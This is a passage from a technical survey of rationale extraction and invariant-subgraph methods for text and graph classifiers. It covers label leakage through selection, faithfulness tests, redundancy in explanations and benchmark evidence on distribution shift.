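This equals one half only if the extractor selects T equally often under both labels. If it selects the full stop in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, a review whose full stop is selected is positive with probability 0.9. As with the gaps left in toxic tweets, the information comes from the extractor's choice, not the full stop itself. A token that is independent of the label in the original texts can therefore still predict the label when an extractor selects it.

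Joint training can amplify a small initial difference. If the extractor happens to select full stops slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as weak evidence for a positive score. The extractor can then reduce the loss by selecting them in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, which strengthens the association the predictor has learned.

Some of the earlier tests cannot detect this. Suppose that in the binary beer example, the extractor selects a full stop when the smell sentence is positive and a comma when it is negative. The punctuation then matches the score as often as the smell sentence does, 90% of the time in both environments, so it passes the stability test. The rest of the review adds 0.211 bits, as it does when the smell sentence is the rationale. Only the test on the remainder alone gives a different result. Its loss falls from 0.469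 bits with the smell sentence as the rationale to 0.258 bits, the same as for the whole review, because the remainder now includes the smell sentence. However, a low loss on the remainder does not prove that the problem exists, since a review that repeats its rationale also produces one.

### The experiment with meaningless fragments

Liu and colleagues trained an extractor to keep about 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them learned to use trivial patterns.

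The second conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that selection created those patterns. This extractor got no feedback from the labels, so it was unlikely to select differently for positive and negative reviews. The predictor trained on fragments also did poorly on validation reviews. The same extractor selected the fragments in both sets, so if its choices had revealed the label in training, they should have revealed it in validation too. Memorisation of the training fragments explains the result better. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contain, because that predictor was trained on full texts.

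The experiment shows that high training accuracy can give an extractor bad feedback. If the predictor can fit almost any fragment, training does little to push the extractor toward a better one.

### Training against an attacker

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose adding a second extractor, the attacker, which is trained to select from each text a fragment that makes the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability for the attacker's fragments, while still learning the correct labels from the ordinary extractor's selections.

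A mixed review could cause trouble, because the attacker may select real praise from a negative review. Suppose the predictor receives a phrase of praise equally often from the ordinary extractor, with target 1, and from the attacker, with target 0.5. Its best output is 0.75, so it still predicts a positive label. If praise is more common in positive reviews, the output is higher. But the predictor's probabilities no longer estimate P(Y | Z), so the tests based on log loss need a newly trained predictor.

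On beer reviews, adding the attacker to Lei and colleagues' method improved agreement with human annotators in all nine combinations of aspect and rationale length. F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points, with the largest gain for appearance (48.8% to 57.8%). Each text result comes from a single random seed. On GOOD-Motif, F1 rose only from 43.2% to 44.6%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

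The attacker usually succeeded against the ordinary predictor, but only about half the time after the predictor had trained against it. The attacker could have succeeded at first by selecting real criticism of another aspect of the beer, so the high initial success rate does not prove that the ordinary predictor relied on meaningless patterns. The later drop mainly shows that the training worked as intended. The better agreement with annotators is more convincing because neither the extractor nor the attacker trained on the annotations.

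### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

Liu and colleagues describe a guarantee often credited to text extractors, that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. This guarantee is limited in the full-stop example because, although the predictor receives only the full stop, the unselected words determine whether the extractor selects it. A test of what the model relies on must therefore change the input and run the extractor again.

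*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties of the selected part of a graph neural network's input. The selected part is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the input changes the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the selected part changes the output. It is strictly faithful if it is both. Sufficiency concerns the model's output, whereas exhaustiveness concerns the label. A model can ignore the rest of the input even when it contains useful information about the label, or rely on it when it contains no such information.

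Real models meet these conditions only to a degree. To measure sufficiency, one keeps Z, makes random changes to R and averages the resulting change d in the model's output. For necessity, one keeps R and changes Z. Azzolin and colleagues put both averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

$$\text{Suf} = e^{-\text{mean } d \text{ when } R \text{ changes}}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-\text{mean } d \text{ when } Z \text{ changes}}$$

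Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, 2 · Suf · Nec / (Suf + Nec), which stays close to the lower of the two. A selection with a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.1 has a faithfulness of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. The difference matters because the whole graph is always sufficient, just as it is always exhaustive.

The ranking of methods by sufficiency depends on how the remainder is changed. On test graphs from new environments in a synthetic motif dataset, CIGA had the highest sufficiency, 85% against 83% for LECI, when the changes included replacing the remainder with one from another graph. When Azzolin and colleagues only deleted edges from the remainder, LECI led by 88% to 86%. These differences are small, but they show that a sufficiency score is hard to interpret without knowing which changes were made.

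Common measures of necessity also fail to penalise padding the selection with irrelevant edges. Suppose only one selected edge affects the output. A test that deletes each selected edge with probability 0.3 removes that edge 30% of the time, however many irrelevant edges are selected with it. A test that deletes a fixed number of selected edges, say three, removes it 30% of the time when ten edges are selected but only 10% of the time when thirty are. In Azzolin and colleagues' test on GSAT, enlarging the selection from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the usual measure from 18% to 21%, while their fixed-number measure fell from 54% to 34%.

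Any such score also needs a baseline. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared the parts that models selected with random subgraphs of the same size. On molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, keeping only the part selected by a method called GISST shifted the predictions by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping only a random subgraph shifted them by only 0.15. A model called ProtGNN had a perfect score of 0.00 on mutagenic molecules, but so did the random subgraphs, so its score is not evidence that it selected the right part.

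### Why a correct subgraph is not enough

Methods for finding invariant subgraphs are usually designed to recover the right edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that recovering them does not make the prediction invariant unless the subgraph is also strictly sufficient. Suppose an extractor recovers the invariant part perfectly, but some change to the rest of the graph still alters the predicted probabilities. The rest differs between environments, so a new environment can contain that change. Two graphs with the same invariant part would then get different predictions.

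The argument is correct if the environments of interest include the harmful change. Strict sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible change to the unselected part, including changes to scaffolds that no chemist could make. A model that responds only to such impossible scaffolds would fail the definition, but its predictions would still be invariant across the environments of interest.

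A second theorem allows the strict condition to hold only approximately. It bounds the gap between the average probability that the model gives the correct label in the training environments and the same average in new ones. The gap is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between the selected part and the true invariant part, in both edges and node features, multiplied by constants for how sharply the model can respond to a change in its input. The second measures how much the predictions change when the remainder changes. Both terms cover the training environments and the new ones.

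The bound makes sufficiency relevant to generalisation, but its constants can be large, so it can't be used to predict the gap. A model can also have a small gap and still be useless. For example, a model that always gives equal probabilities has no gap.

Azzolin and colleagues also tested the relation with LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three synthetic motif datasets. They added each model's faithfulness to a score for how well its selection matched the invariant part. Models with a higher sum tended to have smaller gaps between environments, with correlations of −0.83 for the gap in likelihood and −0.74 for the gap in accuracy. But three methods on three datasets give only nine combinations, which are not independent. We also can't tell from the correlation whether faithfulness matters separately, because the sum combines it with the match to the invariant part.

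### Four routes from the remainder to the prediction

In graph models, the predictor often receives information from the remainder directly. Azzolin and colleagues identify four routes:

- Soft edge weights. If the extractor gives an edge a weight of 0.1 instead of zero, the edge still passes on some information. The narrow ranges of weights that Xu and colleagues found in LECI are an extreme case, because nearly the whole graph gets through.
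- Readout over the whole graph. To classify a graph, the predictor combines the lists of numbers that it computed for the nodes. If it includes nodes outside the selected part, they influence the result.
- Reuse of the extractor's features. The extractor computes each node's list of numbers from the full graph, so a selected node's list already describes its unselected neighbours. The predictor should start again from the original node features.
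- Non-local aggregation. Some networks add a virtual node that exchanges information with every other node, which connects the selected part to the remainder.

Each route has a simple fix. The fixes are to set the weights outside the selection to exactly zero, combine only selected nodes, return to the original features and remove long-range connections. The table gives each method's percentage scores on new environments before and after Azzolin and colleagues applied all the fixes that the method lacked.

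| Dataset | LECI, score | LECI, faithfulness | CIGA, score | CIGA, faithfulness | GSAT, score | GSAT, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif graphs | 85 → 79 | 58 → 55 | 46 → 47 | 38 → 39 | 75 → 64 | 58 → 47 |
| Coloured digits (CMNIST) | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 | 23 → 23 | 36 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 48 → 51 |
| Molecules, assay data (LBAPcore) | 71 → 59 | 43 → 21 | 69 → 66 | 33 → 23 | 70 → 70 | 40 → 38 |
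| Sentences (SST2) | 83 → 81 | 26 → 16 | 76 → 76 | 18 → 15 | 79 → 80 | 22 → 17 |

Changing only the readout raised LECI's score on the coloured digits from 26% to 58%, and all the fixes together raised it to 75%. This suggests that LECI had found much of the digit's shape but scored poorly because colour still reached the predictor. The same fixes helped neither CIGA nor GSAT on these data. Their extractors may have selected the wrong part, in which case restricting the predictor to that part could not help.

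On the assay data, the fixes lowered LECI's score from 71% to 59%. LECI may need information in the remainder, but exact zeros also make training harder, because an edge with a weight of zero gives the extractor little feedback on whether it should have kept that edge. In another experiment, zero weights reduced GSAT's accuracy on the motif graphs from 92% to 53%, and its training accuracy was about as low. Since the motif determines the label, the low training accuracy shows that GSAT failed to learn. The training score should therefore be the first thing to check after such a drop.

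On the assay data and the sentences, faithfulness fell along with the scores, although the fixes were meant to raise it. Azzolin and colleagues found that the extractors tended to give all edges in these graphs similar weights. They also trained an ordinary graph network without an extractor or any method for distribution shift. It scored 69.7% on the assay data and 79.7% on the sentences, close to the specialised models. Focusing on a small subgraph may offer no advantage on these two datasets, so even a high score on them is poor evidence for invariant subgraphs.

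Closing all four routes does not guarantee sufficiency. If a change to the remainder makes the extractor select different edges, the prediction can change even though the predictor never receives the remainder.

### Selections that only pass on the answer

The problem with the full stop also occurs in graphs. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses the term "trivial explanations" for subgraphs that merely let a model reproduce its prediction, and warns that they can be counter-intuitive. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. They use graphs of red and blue nodes, where the label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant to the label. An extractor can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then select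 the violet node if blue is more common and the green node otherwise. The predictor then only has to map violet to positive and green to negative.

This model is always right, and its selection is as small as possible. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution achieves the best possible value of the training objectives of GSAT and four other methods. The theorem assumes that the graph determines the label exactly, that the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices, and that every graph contains a suitable set of uninformative nodes. It does not show that training finds these solutions.

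Training sometimes finds them. The table gives results from ordinary training, with settings chosen to favour small selections. Each rejection rate is the percentage of explanations that a test rejected as unfaithful. The SMGNN method penalises the size of the selection.

| Data and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected after deleting the remainder | What the example explanations highlight |
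|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet nodes |
| Coloured nodes, DIR keeping 1% | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit |
| Sentences, DIR keeping 10% | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation and common function words |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |
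| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |

Accuracy does not separate the good explanations from the bad ones. On the sentence data, a model that highlights punctuation scores within two points of the others. The data made this failure easier, because Azzolin and colleagues ensured that every sentence graph had one comma and one full stop, attached to nothing else. The experiment also had DIR keep 10% of each graph, when it usually keeps about 60%. So ordinary training can produce such selections, but we cannot tell from this experiment how often they occur with typical settings.

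The common test of deleting the remainder can miss them. If the model selected the green node and the test keeps only that node, the extractor selects it again and the prediction stays the same. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) instead puts back parts of the remainder and looks for the largest change in the prediction f:

$$\text{EST} = \max_{Z \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

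G is the original graph and G′ is any subgraph of G that contains the selection. If G′ contains all the green, violet and blue nodes but no red ones, the extractor switches to the violet nodes and the prediction flips. This shows that the model was using the red and blue nodes.

Trying every G′ takes too long, so EST samples a limited number and can miss the one that would expose an unfaithful explanation. It can also reject a faithful explanation, because the model may err on an unusual partial graph. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false rejections to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. EST also cannot detect redundancy, so GSAT's explanations of the sentences passed every time because they left nothing out.

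### Redundant edges and different training runs

If the limit on the size of the selection is too weak, the extractor keeps edges that the prediction does not need. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that these extra edges are the root cause when models that differ only in their random seed give different explanations. Training does not determine which extra edges are kept, so they vary between runs. Choosing settings by validation accuracy makes this worse because it can favour a weak limit. Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate but reduced the harm by combining explanations from several models.

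A model can also select something different when it is given its own selection as a new input. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened often, and that most of the changes affected irrelevant edges on datasets where the relevant edges are known. Continuing to train the extractor and classifier with a penalty on the difference between the first and second selections made the explanations more consistent and improved their quality.

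They argue that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, meaning that a second pass over the selected part gives the same explanation, because that part should lead to the same prediction as the whole graph. This does not follow, because two different selections can give the same prediction. A self-consistent explanation can also be unfaithful. The extractor that selects a green node to pass on the answer can select it again on the second pass, and an extractor that gives every edge the same weight is always self-consistent. The check can reveal an unstable explanation, but passing it is only weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

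Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace the changes to how graph networks calculate an edge's score. The score depends partly on information from neighbouring nodes, which changes when the weights of nearby edges are reduced. They hypothesise that the model learns a firm positive or negative signal for some edges, whose scores stay stable, while the scores of the others depend on their surroundings. When they strengthened the size penalty in SMGNN on a motif dataset, relevant edges also became sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell from 95–97% under weak penalties to 81% under the strongest one. A size limit can thus be too weak or too strong, and Azzolin and colleagues' results show that accuracy may not reveal when it is too strong.

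Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the scores. If an edge has a score of m₁ on the first pass and m₂ on the second, its new score is

$$\max\big(0,\; m_1\,(1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\big)$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 ends up with 0.36, while one that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 keeps 0.784. Across four methods and four datasets, the correction ranked relevant edges higher in all 16 cases, with gains of up to 3.9 points in ROC-AUC. It added about 4–6% to the computing cost, compared with around 400% for combining five models, and using both worked better than combining models alone. The effect on whether predictions survived deletion of the remainder was mixed.

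None of this establishes invariance. If a model consistently relies on a spurious scaffold, the scaffold's edges can have high scores on both passes and in every training run. Stability across runs means that training reliably selects the same part, which may be the wrong one.

### A checklist for a trained model

1. Look at what the extractor selects most often. If it is punctuation or another part with no plausible link to the label, compare the label proportions wherever that part occurs with those where the extractor selects it. A large difference suggests that selection created the signal. For ordinary words, context can explain a difference, since "good" says more about smell when it describes the smell.
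2. Check the model for soft weights, readout over the whole graph, reused features and long-range connections. Close these routes and retrain, then compare both the training scores and the scores in new environments.
3. Keep the selected part, replace the remainder with remainders from other environments and run the whole model again, including the extractor. Report how often and how far the predictions change, and how the replacements were made.
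4. Put back different portions of the remainder, as in EST, and examine the cases where the prediction flips.
5. Repeat the faithfulness measurements with random selections of the same size.
6. Train with several random seeds and measure how much the selections overlap. Check the size of the selection as well, because keeping everything gives perfect overlap.

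## Deciding whether to use the remainder

If a rationale has passed the stability test and the remainder adds information about the label in the available environments, a practitioner can predict from the rationale alone or from the whole input. The whole input gives better predictions while the remainder's relation to the label stays roughly the same, but worse ones if that relation changes enough. The choice depends on how much the relation is likely to change and how harmful a bad prediction would be.

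### The break-even point

In the binary beer example, the predictor that learned from both the smell sentence and the verdict gives a probability of 0.988 to the score they indicate when they agree, and 0.5 to each score when they disagree. Suppose this predictor is used without retraining in a new environment, where the smell sentence still matches the score 90% of the time but the verdict matches it with probability q.

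| Smell sentence | Verdict | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the score | Matches | 0.9q | 0.018 |
| Matches the score | Contradicts | 0.9(1 − q) | 1 |
| Contradicts the score | Matches | 0.1q | 1 |
| Contradicts the score | Contradicts | 0.1(1 − q) | 6.358 |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of

$$1.536 - 1.420\,q$$

This equals the smell sentence's constant loss of 0.469 bits when q is about 0.75, which is the break-even point. Using the verdict lowers the loss by 0.211 bits at q = 0.9 and raises it by 0.925 bits at q = 0.1.

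Because the loss is linear in q, the average loss over many new environments depends only on the average q. Let g be the number of bits saved in an ordinary environment, h the number lost in a bad one, and π the share of environments that are bad. Using the remainder pays on average if

$$\pi < \frac{g}{g + h}$$

When q is 0.9 in ordinary environments and 0.1 in bad ones, the threshold is 19% bad environments, or about one in five. If a bit lost in a bad environment matters ten times as much as a bit saved in an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

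Bits are only a proxy for the practical consequences of a prediction. The verdict may not matter to someone who needs just the likelier score. But it matters to a company that acts only on predictions with a probability of at least 0.95, because the smell sentence alone never produces one. With the verdict, 82% of reviews reach that threshold at q = 0.9, and 98.8% of those predictions are correct. At q = 0.1, 18% of reviews reach it, and only half of those predictions are correct.

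### Sixteen tasks where using everything did better

How often real shifts cross such a threshold has to be measured. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, mostly about people, including income, diabetes, voting and death in hospital. Each task holds out some environments for testing. The income models, for instance, are trained on other parts of the United States and tested on New England.

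They sorted the columns of each table using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the label, and the reverse is implausible. The *arguably causal* set adds features whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly a result of the label. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, former smoking and marital status, while high blood pressure is anti-causal. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat.

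Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of columns, choosing settings by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, using every column gave the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set came next and the causal set last. The differences vary greatly in size. The table gives approximate ranges for the three sets of columns and a constant prediction, read from the plots of four tasks.

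| Task | Environments defined by | Columns: all, arguably causal, causal | Accuracy in new environments (%) | Drop from training environments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25, 17, 4 | 82.5 to 83.5 | 4.2 to 5.0 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26, 21, 11 | 95 to 96 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Income | Region | 23, 15, 4 | 60 to 80 | 2 to 8 |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491, 1,445, 5 | 87 to 89 | 2 to 6 |

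The causal features didn't make the drop smaller either, except for hospital mortality, where the models trained on them gave every patient the majority label. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger with causal features than with all features. In 15 tasks, the drop with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

To allow for mistakes in sorting the features, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set and tried 500 random feature sets per task. Using all the features still worked at least as well in every task except predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. In that task, dropping the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new environment, even though the skill clearly influences the answer. The overall finding was the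 same under balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

The result is partly due to how little information a few columns hold. Five columns out of 7,491 can't describe an intensive-care patient, and in seven tasks the models trained on causal features essentially predicted the majority label. The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison, but even with that set, leaving out the other columns hardly ever reduced the drop.

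The usefulness of anti-causal features is harder to explain. Nastl and Hardt identified such features in five tasks. On their own, these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. One possible reason is that a column that does not influence the label can stand in for a cause missing from the table, as in Zuo and Wang's example.

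This result is only limited evidence about text and graphs, because hand-chosen features differ from learned rationales. An expert picks the same columns for every person, without looking at how well they predict. An extractor picks different words or atoms in each input and is trained to keep the predictive ones, so it is less likely to end up with five weak features and more likely to include a strong correlate. The closest comparison in the study is with invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight tasks. None of them beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns.

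Sixteen tests are also too few to rule out exceptions. If they were a random sample of the shifts that matter, up to 17% of shifts could still favour the causal features (at the 95% confidence level), which is close to the 19% threshold in the beer example. But they are not a random sample, since four of the tables come from the same census survey. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

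They suggest one reason why everyday shifts may be harmless. If environments differ only in how they weight the same cases, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. When labels are noisy, this holds only if the weights depend on the inputs and not on the label, which is covariate shift. With that restriction the argument is sound, and it applies whether or not a feature is causal.

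### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

One objection to such findings is that the usual test data contain no shift strong enough for spurious signals to hurt a model's accuracy. The debate is about a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other kinds of data. Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on shifted data. When the two accuracies are suitably rescaled and plotted with one point per model, the points lie close to a rising line. The line would fall if the models owed their training accuracy to signals that reverse elsewhere, so many researchers concluded that harmful spurious signals are rare.

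Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw a different conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the link between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the new environment or become much noisier.

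The break-even point shows why a mild change is not enough. If verdicts match the score 80% of the time in a new environment instead of 90%, the spurious signal is weaker. But a benchmark built on this environment would still rank the predictor that uses the verdict first, because its loss is 0.400 bits, compared with 0.469 for the predictor that uses the smell sentence alone.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, had already reported that carefully implemented ERM matched the best specialised methods on DomainBed's seven image datasets.

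The coloured digits do meet the condition when the link between colour and label reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the standard methods' worst accuracy stayed far from the median after adding another environment with the usual link, but moved much closer after adding one with the link reversed. A practitioner may therefore gain more from finding one environment where a suspect signal reverses than from changing the training method.

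Such environments also occur naturally, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events like a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. We can predict without a benchmark that a model relying on the tube will miss untreated patients, the ones who still need the diagnosis.

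Those who raise the objection concede that ERM often has the highest accuracy under the shifts in popular benchmarks. A benchmark with a rising line is poor for ranking methods by their resistance to spurious signals, but it may still be a fair sample of the shifts practitioners meet. And if researchers keep only datasets in which spurious signals do harm, those datasets cannot show how common the harm is. The popular datasets aren't a reliable sample either. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the creators of NICO++, a later image benchmark, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found a narrow range.

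### Failures hidden in the average

Popular test sets may also contain harmful shifts that the average hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of a given size on which models that do better on the training distribution tend to do worse. The table gives the largest subsets for which the correlation between the two accuracies is −0.3 or below.

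| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour detection, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour detection, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
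| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation is 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. For the wildlife photographs, it is 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, in which animals are often partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

Choosing the examples after seeing the results weakens this evidence but doesn't invalidate it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. The selected subsets still showed the pattern when the two groups contained different types of network, although the correlations changed in strength. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The selected X-rays also differed medically, with 68% of patients in a category of pleural conditions, compared with 61% overall. However, the study held out models but not examples, so it doesn't establish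 that anyone could recognise in advance the new patients for whom the models will fail.

A falling line can also arise without any spurious signal. In 10% of the beer reviews, the score contradicts the smell sentence. Suppose some models look only at this sentence and differ in how often they follow it instead of guessing. Models that follow it more often would do better overall and worse on those reviews. The line would still fall if the subset also included almost as many ordinary reviews, which would bring it to nearly 20% of the data. In this simple account, the subset can be up to twice as large as the share of misleading examples.

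Three misleading sketches in a hundred would therefore be enough to explain the PACS result, but the chest X-ray result would require more than 38 misleading images in a hundred, so this explanation is much less plausible there. Two checks by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also count against it. First, correlations were near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often. Second, pretrained vision-language models not trained on these tasks had positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. The second result fits a signal learned from the training data better than wrong labels, though the pretrained models may have seen these public images before.

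This reply doesn't affect the result for the test set as a whole, so someone who cares only about average accuracy should still choose the model with the highest accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show whether leaving out the remainder would help the patients in the subset, because none of the networks was limited to a rationale. It does give a good reason to report results by patient group before deciding.

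### Where invariance methods helped

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) varied the strength of a spurious signal. It compared ERM with seven methods for distribution shift, including invariant risk minimisation, on chest X-rays and on the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients. On the unmodified X-rays, none of the seven consistently beat ERM. On the patient records, ERM had a ROC-AUC of 87.9% in a new US region, about the same as a model trained on every region (87.8%). There was no harmful shift to correct, and strong invariance penalties made predictions worse.

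They then added a column that copied the outcome (whether the patient died in hospital) with errors. The copy was wrong 90% of the time in the new region. In the validation region it was right half the time, so it carried no information. The table gives the ROC-AUC in the new region, in percent.

| Copy right in training, on average | Settings chosen on | ERM | Best of the seven methods | ERM without the copy |
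|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Training regions | 30.5 | 40.0 | 87.9 |
| 70% | Training regions | 69.4 | 72.6 | 87.9 |
| 50% | Training regions | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| 90% | Validation region | 67.8 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| 70% | Validation region | 69.7 | 75.7 | 87.1 |
| 50% | Validation region | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.1 |

The first row corresponds to a fall in q from 0.9 to 0.1. The methods helped, but even the best remained worse than guessing. Choosing ERM's settings in the validation region raised its score by 37 points, far more than any of the methods did. Leaving out the column would have been better still. Invariance training is for cases where nobody knows which part of the input is unreliable. When that part is known, these results favour deleting it.

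A model trained in the new region reached 96.3%, while ignoring the copy gave 87.9%. A signal that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, if the predictor is adjusted to it.

### Readjusting the remainder without labels

With some labelled examples from the new environment, one can retrain the part of the predictor that uses the remainder. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes Stable Feature Boosting, which needs only unlabelled examples from the new environment. It uses the stable features to guess their labels, and trains a second predictor on the unstable features to match those guesses. It then corrects this second predictor for the errors in the guesses and combines it with the stable-feature predictor.

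The beer example shows why this can work. The smell sentence gives the right score 90% of the time in every environment. If its errors are independent of the verdict's errors, the two passages agree with probability

$$a = 0.9q + 0.1(1 - q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

We can measure a, the share of reviews with matching passages, without knowing the scores, and then calculate q = (a − 0.1)/0.8. If 18% of new reviews have matching passages, q is 0.1, so the predictor should treat a positive verdict as evidence for a negative score. This adjustment brings its loss from 1.394 bits back down to 0.258. With 400 unlabelled reviews, the estimate of q would usually be within five percentage points of the true value.

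The theory behind the method allows for a stable predictor that is barely better than chance, given enough unlabelled data. But if the smell sentence were right only 55% of the time, the same precision would require more than a hundred times as many reviews.

The correction is valid if the stable features are invariant, predict the label in the new environment, and are independent of the unstable features given the label and environment. Suppose invariance fails and the smell sentence matches the score only 70% of the time in the new environment, while the verdict still matches it 90% of the time. The passages then agree in 66% of reviews, so the formula gives a q of 0.70 and the adjusted predictor gives the verdict too little weight.

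A failure of independence can do more damage. In the FIIF case, the remainder is a noisy copy of the rationale. If verdicts match the smell sentence 90% of the time, the formula gives a q of 1, even though verdicts match the score only 82% of the time. The adjusted predictor would then treat every verdict as certain. The method therefore suits the PIIF case, where the label produces the remainder, but is unsafe in the FIIF case. It is also unnecessary in the FIIF case, because the remainder adds no information about the label beyond what the rationale gives.

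With a related aim, Zuo and Wang's covariate selection (2026) adapts the choice of columns in tabular data to the environment instead of fixing it in advance.

### Inferring the environment from a single input

Xu and colleagues keep the whole graph in their method, DEROG, and try to infer the environment along with the rationale. One network predicts a provisional label. A second uses that label and the graph to compute a list of numbers meant to describe the environment. A third uses the graph, the label and those numbers to give each node a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights serve as the rationale. The final classifier multiplies its node features by the weights, and also receives the provisional label and the environment numbers. Training alternates between the first three networks and the final classifier.

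Xu and colleagues replaced each part with random noise to find out what it contributes. The table gives ROC-AUC for the HIV molecules and accuracy for the tweets and SST2 sentences, all in percent.

| Version | HIV, scaffold, covariate shift | HIV, size, concept shift | Tweets, length, covariate shift | SST2, length, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEROG-v2 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 60.5 | 75.5 |
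| Environment replaced by noise | 69.4 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 69.2 |
| Rationale replaced by noise | 68.9 | 56.3 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Both replaced by noise | 61.1 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| ERM | 72.0 | 61.9 | 57.8 | 71.4 |

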